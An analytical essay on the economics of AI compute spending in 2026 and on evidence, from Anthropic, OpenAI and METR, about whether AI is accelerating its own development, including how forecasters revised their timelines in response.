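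In this example, building at once is the better choice only if losing a year would cost more than $20 billion, which it might in AI. In June, buyers were waiting 15 months for delivery of new chips, so a company that spent a year confirming demand before ordering would have waited more than two years in total for its chips. Owning chips also gives a company flexibility, since it can respond at once if a new method needs a lot of computing.

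Renting hardware can still mean giving up the option to wait for cheaper chips, because providers want long contracts. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that the company has committed to at least $475 billion of future cloud computing, and to as much as $750 billion with chip leases included. Anthropic owes much of this whether or not anyone uses its models, so it has given up most of the option to wait even though it doesn't own the hardware. Many of its customers can cut back or leave at little or no notice, and in June it had only about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come.

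### Is the spending of 2026 excessive?

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald puts their combined plans for the whole year at $720–740 billion and thinks $1 trillion is likely in 2027.

People who defend this spending point to customers who can't get enough computing. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in a year and that Microsoft's grew by 48%. Microsoft's finance chief said that demand still exceeded supply. Anthropic's revenue reached $16.28 billion in the first half of the year, 14 times as much as a year before. Running the models for customers cost it $2.4 billion, so revenue from existing models can evidently cover the cost of the chips they run on.

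The margin is much thinner once research is included. Anthropic spent another $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research in those six months, so it took in about $1.35 for every dollar of the two costs combined. Whether that is a good result depends on what the research produces. Anthropic would be very profitable if it could stop the research and keep selling its current models, but its rivals would soon have better ones.

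OpenAI's finances are the sceptics' strongest evidence. Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) reports that the company took in $10 billion in the third quarter, and Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026) puts its operating loss at more than $10.9 billion. Its annualised revenue hadn't grown for two months, and its quarterly results were nearly 20% below its own projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). The company expects to spend $45 billion more than it takes in during 2026 and $40 billion more in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026).

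The four large cloud companies have more room for error, but less than they had. Their combined free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, fell by 70% in a year to about $62 billion over the latest twelve months. In the third quarter, free cash flow was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Some buyers also seem to have ordered too much. Brokers say some AI start-ups are quietly trying to rent out spare capacity, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*.

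If all four companies together spend $730 billion in one year, they will need to earn roughly $166 billion a year from it, after running costs, to cover depreciation and a 10% return. This assumes that two-thirds of the money goes on short-lived equipment that lasts six years, and the rest on buildings that last twenty. Microsoft spends about that share of its capital budget on such equipment, according to Axios' *Meta and Microsoft report ballooning AI expenses* (2026), and Google's share is similar. The equipment and buildings would lose about $93 billion of value annually, and the 10% return adds $73 billion in the first year. If the equipment lasts only three years, the companies will need about $247 billion a year.

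Some of that spending has nothing to do with AI, and the companies earn money from AI in many ways, including better advertising. Even so, $166 billion is far more than the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI ($50 billion) and Anthropic (which had passed $47 billion by May). The investment makes sense only if revenue keeps growing quickly for several more years.

AI revenue would have to grow much further to support the larger plans. A Chinese commentary, 锦缎's *AI算力资本开支估算* (2026), considers a forecast that implies investment of $3–4 trillion by 2030. It assumes that an industry near the peak of a boom can put 35% of its revenue into capital spending, and concludes that AI would need $8–10 trillion of revenue a year, which would be 6–8% of world output. Several companies are already above 35%. Chalfin and Pugh's *Raising Hyperscaler Capex 2026 Estimates* (2026) projected 54% of sales for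 Meta and 86% for Oracle.

Larger booms have happened before, relative to GDP. By the same Chinese estimate, AI investment is now about 2% of American GDP, while railway investment peaked at around 6% of GDP in Britain and 3–4% in the United States. But investors can lose money on a boom that benefits the country. Many of the first railway shareholders did, though the railways carried passengers for generations afterwards.

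Even if spending on chips proves excessive and investors lose money, the chips will still exist, and whoever buys or rents them cheaply can train models with them. A crash would therefore have little effect on the computing available in the following year. It would mainly cut orders for new chips, which would slow growth in later years. Companies that had waited and still had cash would be best placed to gain.

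The evidence from 2026 suggests that early investment in computing has paid off for some companies and that the demand is real. But the plans for 2027 and beyond assume growth that OpenAI's recent figures don't support, and one company's success at selling software to programmers is little evidence on which to invest trillions of dollars. Rents for computing have fallen for only a few weeks so far, and a fall that lasted a year would be much better evidence of overbuilding.

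### When AI speeds up the research

AI that improves AI raises g, which strengthens the case for waiting to start a long run. The fastest of the 2026 estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected is that methods improve tenfold a year. At that rate, effective compute per dollar grows 13.5-fold a year with hardware included, and the longest worthwhile run drops to 4.6 months. If methods improved a hundredfold a year, it would be about two and a half months. If a laboratory began a nine-month run during a software explosion, its own later work would overtake that run.

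Faster progress can also make today's chip purchases look too large. Meta expects the cost efficiency of its Muse models to improve more than tenfold in the next year. If it is right, the chips it bought to serve this year's requests could serve ten times as many next year, and it will have bought too many unless use grows just as fast.

The argument for buying early is that AI researchers need chips to run on, so a laboratory where AI does much of the work slows its own research by waiting. Gottbrath and colleagues' researcher can wait without this loss because other people improve the computers. Suppose a laboratory's methods would improve tenfold in a year if it bought chips now and put AI researchers to work on them, but only threefold if it waited and copied what others published. Waiting would get it 1.35 times as many chips for the same money, but buying now would make its methods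 3.3 times as good as they would be if it waited. Buying early would therefore give it about 2.5 times as much effective compute.

Ignoring interest, buying hardware a year early is better than waiting if the extra research improves methods by more than 35% beyond what the laboratory would have had anyway. A laboratory that makes a large share of the world's discoveries and keeps them secret can easily reach that threshold. It is hard to reach for a small laboratory, or for any laboratory whose discoveries leak within months, because a rival that waits gets most of the benefit and newer chips as well. The gain would also shrink if too few experiments or good ideas held back the AI researchers.

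Better software can even make an old chip more valuable. If a chip that rents for $4 an hour could do two hours of an expert's work per hour, and the model running on it could do the whole job, companies would bid the rent up closer to the expert's wage. Competition between chip owners would push the rent down again, but only as fast as factories could produce more chips. A laboratory that had waited for cheaper hardware might therefore find none to buy.

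These effects apply to different decisions, so they don't cancel out. Someone who expects AI to speed up research soon has good reason to get chips early and to keep each training run short. But if the speedup doesn't come, a laboratory that signed a five-year contract for computing will have to pay for it out of ordinary revenue, at prices agreed when buyers were in a hurry.

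## What AI laboratories' records show about self-acceleration

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published enough of their own figures for outsiders to examine whether AI has begun to speed up its own development. The figures measure three things: the share of the work that AI does, how much faster researchers work because of it, and how much faster the models improve as a result. A company whose AI writes 90% of its code may be improving its models hardly any faster than before, though people often treat the three measures as one.

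### From code to progress

Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week, spending 16 of them writing code and 24 planning experiments, reading results and talking to colleagues. An AI then does 90% of the coding, and the researcher spends 1.6 hours writing the rest. If checking code takes half as long as writing it, the researcher also spends 7.2 hours checking the AI's code. The week's work now takes 32.8 hours instead of 40, so the researcher is 1.22 times as fast.

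Software progress speeds up by less than the researchers do, because experiments also need chips. If labour and compute matter equally and the elasticity of substitution between them is 1, the pace of software progress is proportional to the square root of researchers' speed, so it rises to 1.10 times what it was. If half of the models' improvement comes from bigger training runs, which the AI hasn't affected, overall progress is 1.05 times as fast. The table shows the results for other researcher speeds.

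| Researchers' speed | Pace of software progress | Pace of overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.22 times (90% of code, with checking) | 1.10 times | 1.05 times |
| 1.56 times (90% of code, no checking needed) | 1.25 times | 1.13 times |
| 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 9 times | 3 times | 2 times |
| 12 times | 3.5 times | 2.2 times |

If a shortage of chips strictly limits the pace of research, the estimates in the lower rows are too optimistic. By the same calculation, if AI has doubled a laboratory's overall progress, its researchers must have become several times faster.

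### How Anthropic counts Claude's share

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure includes only lines that staff accepted into production and that Anthropic could trace to Claude. It probably understates Claude's share, because the tracing has gaps and other automatic tools wrote some of the remaining lines. According to Infobae, the company's October securities filing put the share for September at over 90%.

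The typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. According to the October filing, daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. If both figures measure the same thing, code per engineer rose more than fivefold in one quarter, and nobody thinks research sped up nearly that much. When code costs almost nothing to produce, people ask for a lot of code they would never have paid an engineer to write.

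Some of the extra code is still useful. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years, but presumably no one would have spent that long on it, so it was worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's time. Anthropic also now finds that people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, so review has become the bottleneck. This is an example of Amdahl's law, the principle that the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the pace of the whole.

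In September Anthropic tried to measure research as well as code. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories publish how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they allocate their compute. Anthropic estimates that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

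IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese account of the post, describes how Anthropic measured AI's role in its work. Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded AI's involvement on a six-level scale that Epoch AI had proposed, from none to full autonomy. "Leading" means roughly that the AI does most of the work from a high-level instruction while people supervise. Over 90% of the work involved at least collaboration with AI, and none of it was fully autonomous.

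A model that estimates its own share of the work may well overestimate it, and written records can miss the judgements that people make between tasks. The rise since February is harder to dismiss, because a constant bias would have inflated both figures. But it is weak evidence about speed. If the 26% took no human time and nothing else got faster, staff would be 1.35 times as productive. Most of any larger gain would have to come from the work that people and Claude do together.

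Anthropic has also tested Claude's judgement, the ability that sceptics such as Narayanan consider hardest to automate. The company found 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude only what came before, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared Claude's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestion 51% of the time when it came from Anthropic's best model of November 2025, and 64% of the time when it came from Mythos Preview in April 2026. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. So Claude was getting better at catching mistakes but was still far from matching good human choices.

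### How much faster are the researchers?

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent said Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could with no AI, on projects they would have done anyway. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower.

There is good reason to doubt developers' estimates of how much AI speeds them up. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who worked on projects they knew well. For each of 246 real tasks the developers supplied, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

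The trial tested early-2025 models on large, familiar projects where the developers' own knowledge was hard to beat, so its results don't show how useful the tools of late 2026 are. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already mentions newer data on how AI accelerates developers. The gap of nearly 40 percentage points between the perceived and measured effects on their speed is still relevant. In May, METR (2026) gave people's difficulty in judging such effects as one reason why an earlier Anthropic staff survey was little evidence about risk. It also criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions.

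People can also mean different things by "four times as productive". Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a strict definition. The speed-up is fourfold if the company would be equally happy for all technical staff to lose their AI but be able to do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. According to the essay, a fourfold gain in this sense is very unlikely. METR's note *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* gives a milder reading of the code figures.

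Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that by November, Anthropic's staff were informally reporting a twelvefold speed-up. Nobody has tested this figure with a randomised trial, and it would be hard to find researchers at a leading laboratory willing to give up AI for half their tasks.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on overall progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute and staffing. METR took no payment apart from free use of Claude, mostly for analysing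 the data.

METR measured progress with Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

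METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If the overall pace is 1.9 times normal, AI alone would account for a pace of about 1.7 times normal (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). METR was confident that training compute hadn't started growing faster, but thought that causes other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. It also found that AI couldn't yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers saw "signs of life".

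Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Redaction is a reasonable way to protect trade secrets, but it means the 80% figure depends almost entirely on METR's judgement.

Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just under 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The small difference matters because, as Cotra explains, Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling caused by AI as a threshold. Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the July models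 had crossed an early warning threshold, but agrees that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, reasons backwards from overall progress, as the table above does. To double the rate of overall progress, researchers would have to work roughly four to nine times as fast. They would also have to keep getting faster, because a laboratory that makes discoveries twice as fast also uses up the easy ones twice as fast. Cotra therefore estimates that researchers would need to be about ten times as fast by now, and finds that this fits the staff's twelvefold estimate surprisingly well.

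For overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast as before, software progress must be 2.4 times as fast. If labour and compute have equal weight, researchers must then be 5.8 times as fast. If compute has two-thirds of the weight, which is about its share of laboratories' research spending, they must be about 14 times as fast. All these numbers are uncertain enough that the self-reported figure of 12 is compatible with both, so the fit doesn't show how much a shortage of chips holds research back.

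According to *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), better models add much more research labour than Davidson had expected, if METR is right. Progress also sped up without faster growth in training compute, which is evidence against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps. But there could still be a ceiling on the speed of progress at several times today's pace, because Anthropic hasn't come close to that pace. Davidson now thinks an intelligence explosion is more likely, but that it "could still go either way".

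### Other explanations for the same scores

The most general problem is that METR's estimate depends on which models one compares. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across alternative analyses of the data, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that the index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

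The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist explains the gap differently in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suggesting that Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning as OpenAI, but a year later. OpenAI's models started to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. Anthropic's models didn't speed up in this way until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. Each company sped up once, and the frontier as a whole never reached four times its original pace.

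If this is right, Anthropic's new pace should stay roughly constant, as OpenAI's did, whereas if AI is causing the acceleration, the pace should keep rising as the models improve. A year of scores is too short to distinguish a faster constant pace from a rising one, so the argument depends mostly on METR's hidden evidence. METR accepts part of nostalgebraist's case, since it thinks other causes contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

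Another possibility is that a single model accounts for much of the change. Mythos Preview belonged to a new, larger class of Anthropic model. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that its unusually high score may reflect a training run that used more compute than the usual trend would predict, in which case later models might return to a slower pace. The essay also considers whether Anthropic tunes its models to its internal benchmarks, which would inflate the scores.

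Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the released models alone could be explained by a single jump at Mythos with no other change. The unreleased internal models that METR included keep improving too quickly for that. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that one jump at Mythos, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate, fits the points quite well. This would mean a real acceleration, but a smaller one than METR's headline figure.

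The combined revenue of several companies can also accelerate when each company is growing at a steady rate. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold early in 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year all along, and Anthropic tenfold. Suppose one company starts with revenue of 90 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with 10 and grows tenfold. Their total grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third.

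None of these interpretations has displaced METR's. The late arrival of reinforcement learning explains the timing of the break well, but not why researchers with access to the internal data attributed most of the current pace to AI. It is reasonable to believe that AI is speeding up progress at Anthropic meaningfully, and that 1.7 is towards the upper end of what the public evidence supports.

### OpenAI's falling loss

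OpenAI's record avoids some of these problems, because pretraining loss doesn't depend on how well a company tunes its models for exams. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same test sample, which none of them had trained on. Pachocki published it partly so that laboratories could agree on common limits, and accepted that it would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood.

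Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found that the loss has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as it did before. Going from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76, the loss at which a model began to produce major mathematics, would have taken nearly seven years at the old rate but would take less than one at the new rate. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. If the new rate continues, the loss would fall from 0.76 to that range in five or six months.

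AI assistance is one possible cause of the break, but the timing counts against it. The loss began to fall quickly with models that OpenAI must have started developing before February 2026. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude still led less than 1% of the company's research that month. OpenAI may have been ahead, and AI can help a lot without leading research, but a sevenfold change would be hard to explain this way.

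gw, the commenter who proposed that OpenAI had finally fixed a long-standing problem with pretraining, adds some dates. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from about March 2026, known as Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Five or six months seem to separate it from GPT-6.2 Astra, and the largest training runs take three or four. That leaves time for OpenAI to repair its methods and then scale up quickly with computing power that it already had. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but considers it the explanation that others have to beat.

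A research backlog is a good candidate explanation because it requires no new kind of cause. It is also testable, since two years of stored-up research can be used only once. If the loss keeps falling at 0.156 a year through 2027, this explanation will become much less convincing.

Part of the break might come from the measurement. Loss is an average per token, and OpenAI changed the way it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new method needs 4% fewer tokens for the same code, each token carries more information and is harder to guess. A model as good as GPT-4 would then score about 0.95 instead of 0.91. That difference equals nearly two years of progress at the old rate, so an uncorrected change could have hidden real improvement before 2026 and made the later break look sharper. Don't Worry About the Vase notes this concern, along with Ord's worry that the shape of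 the whole graph is an artefact. The blog doubts Ord's explanation, though OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small.

A change of tokens in 2024 can't explain a fall that began in 2026, but a change in training data might explain some of it. If OpenAI gave its recent models a larger proportion of code, or code more like its own, their loss would fall faster on this sample than on other kinds of text. Results on a fixed sample of ordinary prose would help rule this out.

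The broad capability indices also show no break in trend to match the one in the loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output. A base model's loss measures how well it predicts the next token, whereas a finished model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers. If the newest models gain less from this reasoning than earlier ones did, a large improvement in prediction could lead to only an ordinary improvement in answers. METR gave this explanation in a note that it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual research.

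Pretraining accounts for only part of progress. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* compared reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. Among models with the same pretraining loss, capability scores rose 52% as fast as at the frontier of such models, with an interval of 35% to 75%. If the leading laboratories are similar, a sevenfold change in how fast loss falls would change the overall pace of progress by much less. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on December 4, but the two companies use different test texts and tokens, so their figures are hard to compare directly.

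### What forecasters concluded

The METR assessment had a large effect on professional AI forecasters. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, had built a model of how automation would speed up research. In August, even the model's most aggressive settings gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded that METR's report implied a 1.7-fold speed-up, and they revised their forecasts within days.

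They used several methods to forecast a milestone they call the Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. Previously, the member of the group who expected it soonest gave it a 50% chance before 2029. Now all of them think it will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

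| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in staff's self-reported speed-up | mid-2028 |
| Extend the growth in the share of research that AI does at Anthropic | late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in speed-up per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only runs of their own model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

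Most of the methods start from METR's estimate or from figures Anthropic produced about itself, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If AI were actually speeding up progress 1.3-fold, several rows would move later together. Extrapolating the share of automated work is especially risky, because the last tasks people hand over may be the ones AI does worst. Lifland and colleagues say they couldn't reach strong conclusions about why their model had failed, so it is hard to know how far to trust the corrected version.

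Others also expected too little. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026, and that METR's own team hadn't expected substantial acceleration. Davidson was also surprised by the size of the speed-up. Yet several weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5.

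These misses are a good reason not to dismiss a forecast just because it sounds extreme. But they count as misses only if METR's estimate is about right. If progress at Anthropic has sped up only 1.3-fold, which wouldn't have surprised METR, Greenblatt's prediction was a good one.

The AI Futures Project's own forecasts have erred in both directions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress during 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. By November 2026, however, they judged that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the same scenario. Progress on benchmarks can be behind the scenario while the speed-up is ahead of it, but the combination is odd and might mean that one of the two measurements is wrong.

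The forecasts have also moved a lot in a short time. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's central date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, mostly because coding agents had improved faster than expected. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed the forecasts little in August. The much larger revision three months later depended more on METR's report than on any other source, so the group's confidence about 2027 is based heavily on evidence that its members haven't seen.
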